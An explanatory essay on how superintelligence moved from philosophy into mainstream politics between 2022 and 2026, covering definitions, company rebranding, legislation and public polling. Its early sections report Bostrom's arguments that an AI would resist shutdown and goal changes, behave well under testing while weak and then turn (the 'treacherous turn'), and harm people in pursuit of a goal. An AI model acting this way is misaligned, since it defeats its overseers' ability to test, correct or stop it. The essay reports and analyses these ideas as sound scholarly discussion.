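# How superintelligence became a mainstream political topic, 2022 to 2025

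## The idea before 2022 and the main events since

Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. For half a century, superintelligence interested a few mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists, and many science-fiction writers. Between late 2022 and the end of 2025, company heads, legislators, actors and pollsters took it up as well. They mostly repeated old arguments, and the two most influential statements of those arguments are a 1965 paper and a 2014 book.

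### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good, the British statistician who wrote the paper, had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. He tried out the material in talks in 1962 and 1963 and finished the text in May 1964, according to a note by Good reproduced in the flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964*.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good argued that the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how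 to keep it under control", a condition that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

Good defined the machine as one that beats every human at everything intellectual, so it must also beat them at designing machines. The definition does not determine how large the later improvements will be. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the successor manages only a further 5%, the next one 2.5%, and so on, with each gain half the one before. Capability then levels off about 21% above the starting point. Good's conclusion requires the gains to hold up or grow from one generation to the next. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but gave no argument on this point.

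Good did not mean the paper as a warning either, and opened it with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he spent much of the paper on a theory of how the brain works. He found it curious that people so rarely made his point about self-improving machines outside science fiction.

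### Bostrom's book and the problem of control

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, turned the speculation into a book-length argument about danger, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than humans in "virtually all domains of interest". The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) pointed out about a similar wording of Bostrom's that computers have long outperformed people in narrow fields such as arithmetic and chess. Without the range of domains, the definition would therefore cover a pocket calculator. The definition does not specify how the intellect comes about. Bostrom considered several routes, including genetic enhancement and the computer emulation of human brains, and judged AI the most plausible.

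His reasons for thinking a superintelligence would be hard to control rest on two claims that *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) had made earlier. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a system could be brilliant at pursuing an aim no person would value, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He argued that the thesis holds even if there are objective moral truths, since a system might plan superbly and still lack whatever ability is needed to grasp them. The thesis is about what is possible and doesn't predict which goals engineers will actually produce, although Bostrom thought a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build than a human-like set of values.

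According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. An agent is more likely to achieve a future goal if it is still running then, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down, even if nobody gave it any concern for its own survival. For similar reasons, it would tend to resist changes to its goals and to gather resources. Bostrom allowed for exceptions. For example, an agent might rewrite its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain.

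In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview published that September, Bostrom (2014) combined the two claims in an example that became famous. A superintelligent agent whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might eliminate humans because they could switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because their bodies contain atoms it could use. In response to the suggestion that people could just pull the plug, he asked whether the other great apes would stand a much better chance against us if every human had an off-switch at the back of the neck. He described the danger as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

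Bostrom did not think that testing would settle whether a system was safe. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (2014), an extract from his book, describes what he called the treacherous turn. A system whose goals differ from those of its makers may have good reason to cooperate while it is weak, because misbehaviour would get it shut down or altered. Researchers would then see good behaviour in the laboratory from both safe and unsafe systems. The turn can also happen without any early deceit. Bostrom imagined a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and earning money. Later it becomes capable enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more completely.

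Critics mostly went for the explosion. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review in the journal *Futures*, collected several of their objections:

- The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate mental skills, with no one place at which to improve it, so he could see no plausible way for one project to pull far ahead of the rest of the world.
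- The researcher Katja Grace looked at Bostrom's model, in which the growth of intelligence equals the effort spent on it divided by the difficulty of improving it. She found surprisingly little evidence that funding, a stand-in for effort, had a strong relationship with later progress in other technologies.
- Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, suggested that AI research might run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity.

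These objections challenge the step that Good had left undefended. If they are right, a badly chosen goal would still be a problem, but people would have more time to notice it and other systems of similar strength to respond with. Brundage considered the question open and concluded that Bostrom had at least shown that it deserved immediate research. Wilks was more critical. He complained that Bostrom had declared AI dangerous without diagnosing its methods in detail, whereas Joseph Weizenbaum, who warned the public about his own chatbot ELIZA in the 1970s, had at least built the system first. That is a fair description of the book, since Bostrom was reasoning about hypothetical agents and nobody in 2014 had a system on which to test his reasoning.

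### A small circle with famous friends

Few organisations worked on the problem, and they were closely connected. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California under an earlier name. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which opened in 2005. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and, in March 2014, the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The physicist Max Tegmark was FLI's president. In early 2015, Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, described FLI as still run by volunteers.

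Much of the debate took place on blogs and online forums. Grace published her analysis of Bostrom's book on LessWrong, a discussion site with close ties to MIRI. A LessWrong post titled *Research priorities for artificial intelligence* announced FLI's 2015 open letter and drew ten comments.

A few rich donors paid for much of this. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million in January 2015 for research grants, and FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 projects in the first round. Brundage reported that $1.5 million of Musk's gift would go towards a centre led by Bostrom. In 2021 FLI announced a further $25 million programme with money from Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who had made his fortune in cryptocurrency.

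Some of the people building AI shared the concern. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI with Musk and others at the end of 2015, wrote that year that Bostrom's book was the best thing he had read on the risks of AI. Bill Gates recommended it too. The Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016) quoted Stephen Hawking's remark that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" and Musk's remark that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", which were probably the two most widely repeated.

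### The open letter of 2015

FLI held a private conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015, which Tallinn helped pay for (Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The future of artificial intelligence*, 2015). The conference led to an open letter, which more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January (CSER, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015). The number of signatories later passed 11,000.

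The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommends more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and adds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Its signatories ask for no law, regulator or pause, and the word "superintelligence" does not appear in the text.

Superintelligence appears only towards the end of the research agenda attached to the letter, in the last paragraphs on long-term control. The agenda, republished as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), begins with forecasts of the labour market, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and methods for proving that software meets its specification. Russell and colleagues treat public policy as a subject for study and ask which policies might be worth examining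 and by what criteria. In discussing superintelligence, they quote a 2008–09 expert panel, convened by the field's main scientific society, which reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but still wanted more work on making complex systems predictable. They defend modest spending by comparing it to home insurance, which people buy without expecting the house to burn down.

The text was cautious enough to attract almost anyone. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hawking signed it, as did the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, the prominent researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Tegmark had wanted common ground between people who saw superintelligence as an existential risk and people such as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage was giving the field a bad name. The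 signatures are therefore good evidence that many leading researchers thought safety was worth studying, but they do not reliably indicate how many of them expected superintelligence or feared it.

### Almost no place in politics

The idea was famous before 2022 but had little influence on government policy. In October 2016, a White House committee on technology concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy. The European Commission's first draft of the EU's AI Act, published in April 2021, sorted systems by intended use and included no separate rules for general-purpose models. Andrew Yang built his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination around automation, but he talked about lost jobs. The British government came closest to an exception when it wrote in its National AI Strategy of September 2021 that it took the long-term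 risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously, though it proposed no law on it.

Part of the explanation may be that the people who were worried rarely asked for legislation. Brundage found that Bostrom's book offered principles, such as slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but little on which technologies or how. In his 2014 interview, Bostrom called the question of whether to stop building AI "somewhat idle" because he saw no prospect of anyone doing so. FLI did call for laws in 2018, and Musk and DeepMind's founders signed, but those laws were against lethal autonomous weapons.

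### From ChatGPT to the end of 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try free online, on 30 November 2022. Over the next three years the public became familiar with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Salience, the weight people give an issue compared with others, is separate from both their familiarity with it and their opinion of it.

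| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model. |
| 22 March 2023 | FLI publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. |
| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman testifies on AI before a US Senate subcommittee. |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. |
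| 30 October 2023 | President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI safety. |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The British government hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force. |
| 29 September 2024 | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. |
| 20 January 2025 | President Donald Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day back in office. |
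| 30 June 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg announces Meta Superintelligence Labs. |
| 1 July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, a transparency law for developers of frontier models. |
| 22 October 2025 | FLI publishes a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an executive order directing federal officials to challenge state AI laws. |

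The year 2026 is a useful test of whether three years of attention produced durable policy, meaning policy that stays in force and is applied after attention falls or the government changes. Policy is under pressure that year because California's new law took effect on 1 January, three weeks after the president moved against state rules of that kind, and because Americans elect a new Congress in November.

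## What the word "superintelligence" means and how its use grew

Defining superintelligence by comparing machines with people, as Bostrom did, means deciding how many fields the machine must excel in, whom it must beat and by how much. The companies, campaigners and legislators who took up the word after 2022 made different choices, and several left at least one of these points open. Some added conditions that have little to do with ability, such as that the system must serve people or stay under their control.

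### The rival definitions

OpenAI used the word in two company posts within four months of releasing GPT-4. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote of "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. This forecast gives an idea of the scale they had in mind, but it is not quite a definition. The Decoder, an AI news site, noted in *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* that they had not specified the term further. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as an autonomous system that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so a system far beyond AGI would presumably be able to work on its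 own.

Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike used a looser phrase that July, "AI systems much smarter than us", in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The post announced a research team to make such systems follow human intent. In a footnote, they explained that they had chosen "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability. They did not know how fast the technology would develop, so they preferred to aim at the harder problem. They did not list the tasks at which such systems would be smarter, but their worry was fairly specific. Developers train AI systems partly by having people judge the output, and people cannot reliably judge work they cannot follow. AI output could become too hard for people to follow in one field long before it does in the rest.

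FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, the open letter of October 2025, has a definition close to Bostrom's. Its preamble describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This is a demanding standard, but it doesn't cover autonomy, the system's goals or who controls it. Safety appears only in the signatories' demand for a prohibition that lasts until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the demand in a draft bill the following March.

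Mark Zuckerberg gave no threshold for superintelligence in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025. He wrote that it was "now in sight" and that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves. Most of the letter describes an assistant for everyone that would know its user deeply and help with their goals, probably through glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. Zuckerberg contrasted this with unnamed others in the industry who, he wrote, want to use superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work. "Personal" therefore describes who directs the system and for what purpose. An assistant could fit his description even if it were less capable than human experts in fields such as accounting and medicine.

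Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, begins from the usual distinction between AGI and superintelligence, but *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) proposes building something else. His "humanist superintelligence" would tend towards a single domain, have limited autonomy and always serve people. His main example is medical diagnosis, where he reports that a Microsoft system solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, against about 20% for human doctors. He argues that a set of specialised systems like this would be easier to contain than one that is good at everything.

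That may well be true, but if one field is enough, the definition also covers the pocket calculator, which Bostrom's wording excluded. Microsoft also includes the desired outcome in the definition. A shorter statement by Suleyman describes humanist superintelligence as advanced AI "designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". Under this wording, a system deliberately designed to be dangerous would not count as humanist superintelligence.

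Legislators need a definition that a court could apply, and the sponsors of the US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act changed theirs within three weeks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026, before releasing its full text. Their summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A statement from Sanders's office that day, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*, referred instead to systems that "surpass human intelligence". When they introduced the bill on 23 September, their release described an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New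 Federal Agency*.

The changes matter because "match" includes much of what other people call AGI, and a broad range of domains could be far fewer than most domains. Neither summary specifies whether the human is an average adult or a leading expert, which could make an even bigger difference. In both summaries, the ban also covers any AI capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. A system with quite narrow skills could therefore be banned if those skills were dangerous enough. The bill gives a number only for the "advanced" systems whose development it would pause. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports this number as 10²⁵ computing operations in training.

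A year earlier, the Republican senator Josh Hawley had put the term into the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill to create a federal testing programme. The bill's definition includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance, according to a summary by the legislative tracker Congress Docket.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump gave the word its widest official meaning when he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order, which Business Today quotes in *'AI is like fake news'*, defines the new terms as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence. The legal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people, which very probably includes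 email spam filters. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new federal definition. In early December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI".

### One hard case

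A hypothetical system could outdo experts at proving new theorems and writing software but be unable to run a business unaided, because it misjudges customers, forgets what it agreed with a supplier and needs someone to tell it what to do next. None of the people who wrote these definitions has said whether such a system would meet them, so the answers in the table are inferences from the wording.

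| Definition | Does the system count? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Dramatically more capable than even AGI" (May 2023) | No | It is not autonomous enough to be AGI in the first place. |
| "Much smarter than us" (July 2023) | Unclear | The phrase is not tied to any range of tasks. |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | No | Running a business is largely cognitive work, and many people do it better. |
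| Personal superintelligence (July 2025) | Unclear | There is no threshold, and the description is about helping a user. |
| Humanist superintelligence (November 2025) | Yes, if people can control it | One domain is enough, and limited autonomy is part of the design. |
| Ban bill, summary of 3 September 2026 | Arguable | Mathematics and coding include a great many tasks, but perhaps not a broad range of domains. |
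| Ban bill, release of 23 September 2026 | Probably not | Two fields are not most domains, though its hacking skills might bring it in by the other route. |
| Executive order (September 2026) | Yes | All AI counts. |

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman said it was missing "many things quite important", such as the ability to keep learning after launch. In *'It's missing something'*, Milmo and Kerr took this to mean that such systems lacked the autonomy to hold down a full-time job.

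It also exposes a weakness in the stricter definitions for anyone who worries about Good's intelligence explosion. Mathematics and programming are the main skills needed for AI research. A system that was very bad at running a shop might still help its makers build a much more capable successor, and the important decisions might already have been made by the time a machine met the Statement's standard. Casar seems to have seen this difficulty. He told reporters that the bill targeted recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The Standard adds that the bill would restrict systems that could help to create a superintelligence. A broad definition would also cover such systems, but it would cover many harmless ones too, as the executive order shows.

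### From "AGI" to "superintelligence"

Until 2025 the industry usually called its goal AGI. OpenAI had AGI in its founding mission, Musk started xAI in 2023 to build it, and Zuckerberg spoke of "building full general intelligence". In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond that, for superintelligence.

By August many of the same people had turned against the older term, AGI. Goldman (2025) collected examples in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but now urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI, which he said distracted from building useful products. The researcher Andrew Ng and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, both called AGI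 overhyped.

The complaint about usefulness has some basis. Peter Voss, who helped popularise the term in the early 2000s, used it to mean a system that could reliably do any cognitive task a competent human can. Other researchers required expert-level ability in every field, and OpenAI's charter uses economic output as the measure. But these differences were just as wide in January, when Altman was happy to use the word. Goldman gave more weight to GPT-5, which many people had expected to be a breakthrough but was an incremental improvement.

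OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would also have been a commercial reason to prefer the word "superintelligence" to "AGI", although no executive is on record as giving that reason. "AGI" had contractual consequences, and none of the reported terms depended on "superintelligence". If OpenAI's board had declared that the company had achieved AGI, the agreement would have restricted Microsoft's access to later technology, and Microsoft was reportedly pushing to remove that clause. The agreement also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI alone and capped the size of the models it could train, Fortune (2025) reported. The two companies settled new terms in late October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any claim of AGI, and Microsoft became free to pursue it alone, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's vision for Humanist superintelligence*. Suleyman announced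 his superintelligence team about a week later.

Suleyman said he chose the word because he rejected "narratives about a race to AGI". He also disliked "superintelligence" on its own, so he added the adjective, writing that Microsoft was not building an "ill-defined and ethereal" superintelligence. Zuckerberg gave no reason for his choice of word.

Critics offered less charitable explanations. Max Tegmark of FLI told Goldman that Altman was trying to avoid regulation, and compared him to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. That motive could explain why a company would stop saying "AGI", but it does less to explain why one would start saying "superintelligence", which is if anything a more alarming word. By that autumn, Hawley and Tegmark's own organisation were using it in demands for regulation. David Bader, a computer scientist at the New Jersey Institute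 of Technology, gave an explanation that fits Meta better. He told Milmo and Kerr that the rush to claim superintelligence reflected "competitive positioning" more than technical breakthroughs, and that companies wanted to attract talent and investment.

The change was also far from complete. OpenAI called GPT-5 a "significant step on the path to AGI" the same month Altman disowned the term, and Google presented a new model that week as a step towards AGI. Executives at Anthropic and Google DeepMind still described themselves as "AGI-pilled". Some who welcomed the end of AGI talk did not want superintelligence to replace it. The market strategist Shay Boloor called the shift "very healthy", saying that investors reward execution rather than vague stories about "someday superintelligence". Meta and Microsoft adopted "superintelligence" as the name of their goal, but much of the rest of the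 industry used both terms or kept to "AGI".

### Names on the door

Safe Superintelligence was the first prominent company to put the word in its name. Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, a month after he left OpenAI, which had by then disbanded the team that he and Leike led. The founders announced that their only goal was to build a safe superintelligence and that they would sell nothing else along the way, but they did not define the term. By September they had raised $1 billion from investors without having a product.

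Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo on 30 June 2025. He put Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, in charge as Meta's chief AI officer. The new name covered Meta's existing AI product teams and its long-standing research laboratory, where many people kept doing the same work, as well as a new group working on the next models.

Zuckerberg published his letter on personal superintelligence a month later, on the day Meta reported its quarterly results. *Meta Pivots on AI Under the Cover of a Superb Quarter* (Lee, 2025) interprets the letter as a message first to users, then to the new team and potential recruits, which supports Bader's point about talent. The evidence on investment is weaker. *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg laid out his AI vision that outperformed Q2 expectations* (Gerut, 2025) reports that the shares soared, but Meta had also had an excellent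 quarter, so it is impossible to tell how much the vision contributed.

### What the published counts cover

No reliable published series seems to track the word "superintelligence" in internet searches, news articles, company filings, earnings calls or parliamentary records. Existing counts cover "AI" or "artificial intelligence" instead.

The best-known figure comes from the financial data firm FactSet. It searched the transcripts of all S&P 500 companies that held earnings calls between 15 September and 4 December 2025 and found the term "AI" on 306 calls (Estrada, 2025, *Earnings calls citing 'AI' surge in 2025 as 'uncertainty' mentions fade*). This was the highest number in ten years, above the previous record of 292, for the second quarter of 2025, and the ten-year average of 86. FactSet counted calls, not mentions, so a call that mentioned AI once counts as much as one that mentioned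 it many times.

*The Corporate Buzzword Cycle*, by the writer Dror Poleg, tracks nine phrases in the annual reports that listed companies filed with US regulators from 2001 to 2025. For each year, Poleg divides the number of reports that contain each exact phrase by the number that contain the words "annual report". He finds that "artificial intelligence" has become the dominant phrase of the nine. His method misses reports that say only "AI", and he warns that a mention may be critical, incidental or legally required.

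Neither count can replace the missing one for "superintelligence". A bank that tells investors about its customer-service chatbot adds to the total for "AI" but isn't talking about superintelligence. Talk of AI could triple while talk of superintelligence stayed flat, or the other way round. Suleyman wrote in November 2025 that it felt as if everyone in AI was talking about the dawn of superintelligence, but this is his impression of his own industry.

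It is hard to measure how often the term is used over time because its spelling and meaning vary. People write "superintelligence", "super intelligence", "artificial superintelligence" and "ASI", and an exact-phrase search for one will miss some of the others. Since June 2025, a routine news story about hiring at Meta may contain the word because it is part of a department's name. From late September 2026, a US government agency that follows the executive order will write "Super Intelligence" even when it means a system for sorting benefit claims. A count of federal documents containing the term could therefore rise sharply that autumn even if no one in government had considered machines that outperform people.

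The record shows that company research teams were using the word "superintelligence" by 2023, and that it appeared in company names by 2024 and in the text of a Senate bill by 2025.

### How a shared word hides disagreement

People who seem to disagree about superintelligence may have compatible goals, because they can mean different things by the word. For example, a company executive might say that everyone should have a superintelligence, meaning an assistant in a pair of glasses, while a campaigner says that nobody should build one, meaning a machine that outperforms all humans at essentially everything.

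In practice, companies tend to use the strong and weak meanings together. In his letter, Zuckerberg wrote of AI that improves itself and of "novel safety concerns", and said that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, read this caution as a possible retreat from the company's earlier policy. All this suggests the powerful kind of system that campaigners fear, but the product Zuckerberg went on to describe was a helpful companion. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI 'superintelligence'*, wondered why the pitch felt so underwhelming next to the sums he was spending. Campaigners and Meta could therefore quote different halves of the letter, both accurately, to support different meanings of the word.

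FLI's disagreement with OpenAI's 2023 posts is real, and clearer definitions would not settle it. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever meant much the same kind of system as FLI does, and they wrote openly about existential risk. They wanted an international authority, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, that could inspect the most advanced projects. But they thought that stopping superintelligence altogether would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", and might require something like a global surveillance regime, which could still fail. FLI is asking for the prohibition they thought unworkable.

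Suleyman's position is harder to classify. He wrote that nobody he had met could give a reassuring answer to how people would keep a constantly self-improving system safe, an argument that campaigners for a ban could also make. Yet his team has "Superintelligence" in its name, and a ban in the Statement's terms would allow the medical system he most wants to build.

The confusion peaked in September 2026. On the 22nd, a week before he signed his order, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence" and not rein it in. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill the next day, and Casar attacked the president for wanting to encourage something that could kill countless people. Common Dreams wrote that it was apparent Trump did not know the word had a specific meaning. Trump said he used it because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The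 two sides were therefore partly talking about different things, but agreeing on a definition would not have reconciled them, because someone who wants to encourage all AI without restraint presumably wants to encourage the most advanced kind too.

A court would use the definition in the bill, whatever the president calls AI, but voters have less guidance. By December the White House was promoting a competition for children to explore "super intelligence", Giella reported. Meanwhile Wang, whose company had promised everyone a personal superintelligence, was warning that the technology was coming soon and that leaders must not allow a "handover" of society to AI. Two people who agreed about everything else could give opposite answers to a survey question about superintelligence if one first heard the word through the competition and the other through the warning, unless the pollster defined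 it.

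## How much the public cares, and how that is measured

Polls on AI measure four things: whether people have heard about it, whether they worry about it, whether they support a policy on it, and whether it affects how they vote. The percentages differ widely, and campaigners and journalists often quote one measure as though it were another.

### Four measures

The Pew Research Center (2023) measured awareness by asking American adults how much they had heard or read about AI. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, 26% answered "a lot". By the following summer 33% did, and only 10% had heard nothing at all. The question did not measure whether people viewed AI favorably.

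Most headlines report worry. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Yet half of the same people said it was good for them personally.

Some pollsters ask people what they want done about AI. In a Politico poll of September 2026, 48% favoured pausing development of more advanced AI models and 31% favoured continuing, according to Common Dreams. To measure the effect on votes, Pew asked registered voters that autumn how important various issues were to their midterm vote, and 44% called AI very important (Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026)).

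Only policy support and effects on the vote bear directly on politics. A legislator who learns that people are frightened of AI still doesn't know what they want done about it. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% of respondents saw that risk without favouring a pause. Policy questions show legislators which measures would be popular, and vote questions show whether they might lose seats by ignoring them. Awareness and worry matter indirectly, since people seldom demand action on something they have never heard of or don't mind.

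Voters who care a great deal about AI may still choose on other grounds if they see no difference between the parties. In October 2026, according to Daily Sabah, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that about 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on AI, and that only about half of Republicans and Democrats thought their own party would handle it better.

### Why "most important problem" questions give low figures

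Polls on health care show how much the form of a question matters. When Gallup asked Americans in October 2025 to name the most important problem facing the country, 6% said health care, and even the top answer, poor leadership and government, reached only 28% (The Daily Beast's *CNN’s Data Guru Stunned by Americans’ Shift on the Economy*). Two months later, AP and NORC let people name up to five issues they wanted the government to work on, and about 4 in 10 mentioned health care (AP's *These are Americans’ biggest priorities for the government in 2026*, 2025). When Pew gave registered voters a list of issues in October 2026, 68% called health care very important to their vote.

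Opinion changed a little over that period. AP's figure had risen from about a third a year earlier, as cuts to health subsidies approached. But that change is far too small to explain the gap between 6% and 68%, most of which must come from how the questions were asked. Unlike a question about AI alone, one that lets people name only one issue leaves out those who consider AI the country's second most serious problem. If it is also open-ended, people have to think of AI unprompted.

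Only 3% of voters in an NBC News poll of October 2026 picked AI data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems, as the country's most important issue (Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026)). This low figure is still informative because voters can't choose a candidate's positions separately. A voter who dislikes a candidate's position on AI but likes their economic plan has to decide which matters more, and most voters rank the economy higher. When Pew let people call as many issues as they liked very important, the economy came first with 84% and AI came eleventh of sixteen, just behind gun policy and abortion.

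### Polls about superintelligence

One of the best-known polls comes from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI, which commissioned YouGov in September 2023. Vox, the first to report the results, wrote that 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. The poll also tested five versions of the argument that America must build powerful AI before China does, and most respondents rejected each one. In one version, 67% wanted to restrict how powerful models can become even at the risk of American companies falling behind, and 14% disagreed. Vox treated superintelligence and AGI as the same thing, so its readers could not tell which of the two the public opposed.

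The Future of Life Institute published its own poll alongside its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The release gives no sample size or interview dates, and it defines superintelligence as outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, a lower bar than the Statement's "essentially all".

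Max Tegmark, FLI's president, used the 5% to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support this, because the 95% includes everyone who did not endorse unregulated development. That would include people who were unsure and people who want superintelligence soon but with some rules. The 64% is a much better measure of how many people agree with the Statement.

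Sponsors choose a poll's questions and decide which answers to publicise, but a firm without an obvious stake in a ban obtained a similar result, so campaign sponsorship probably accounts for little of the majority. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs company, asked 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026 about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of these voters, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). It is harder to know how firm these opinions are, because many respondents may never have thought about the subject before the pollster defined it. As Vox conceded, answers about a technology that does not exist yet are also difficult to interpret.

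Support for a specific bill is even harder to interpret. On 10 September 2026, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported that a large majority of voters supported the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Its sponsors had not yet introduced the bill, so nearly everyone who backed it must have been judging the pollster's description of it.

### Polls about the danger of AI in general

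Most independent pollsters ask about AI as a whole, and small differences in wording have large effects. The 63% in Politico's poll counts everyone who saw a "certain" to "moderate" risk that AI could wipe out human society. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll a few weeks later, 33% rated human extinction a "high risk" of AI's growth. These results are compatible, because many people evidently think extinction is a real possibility but not a high risk. Respondents to the second poll were more likely to see a high risk of nearer dangers, with 73% choosing AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% choosing AI eliminating many jobs.

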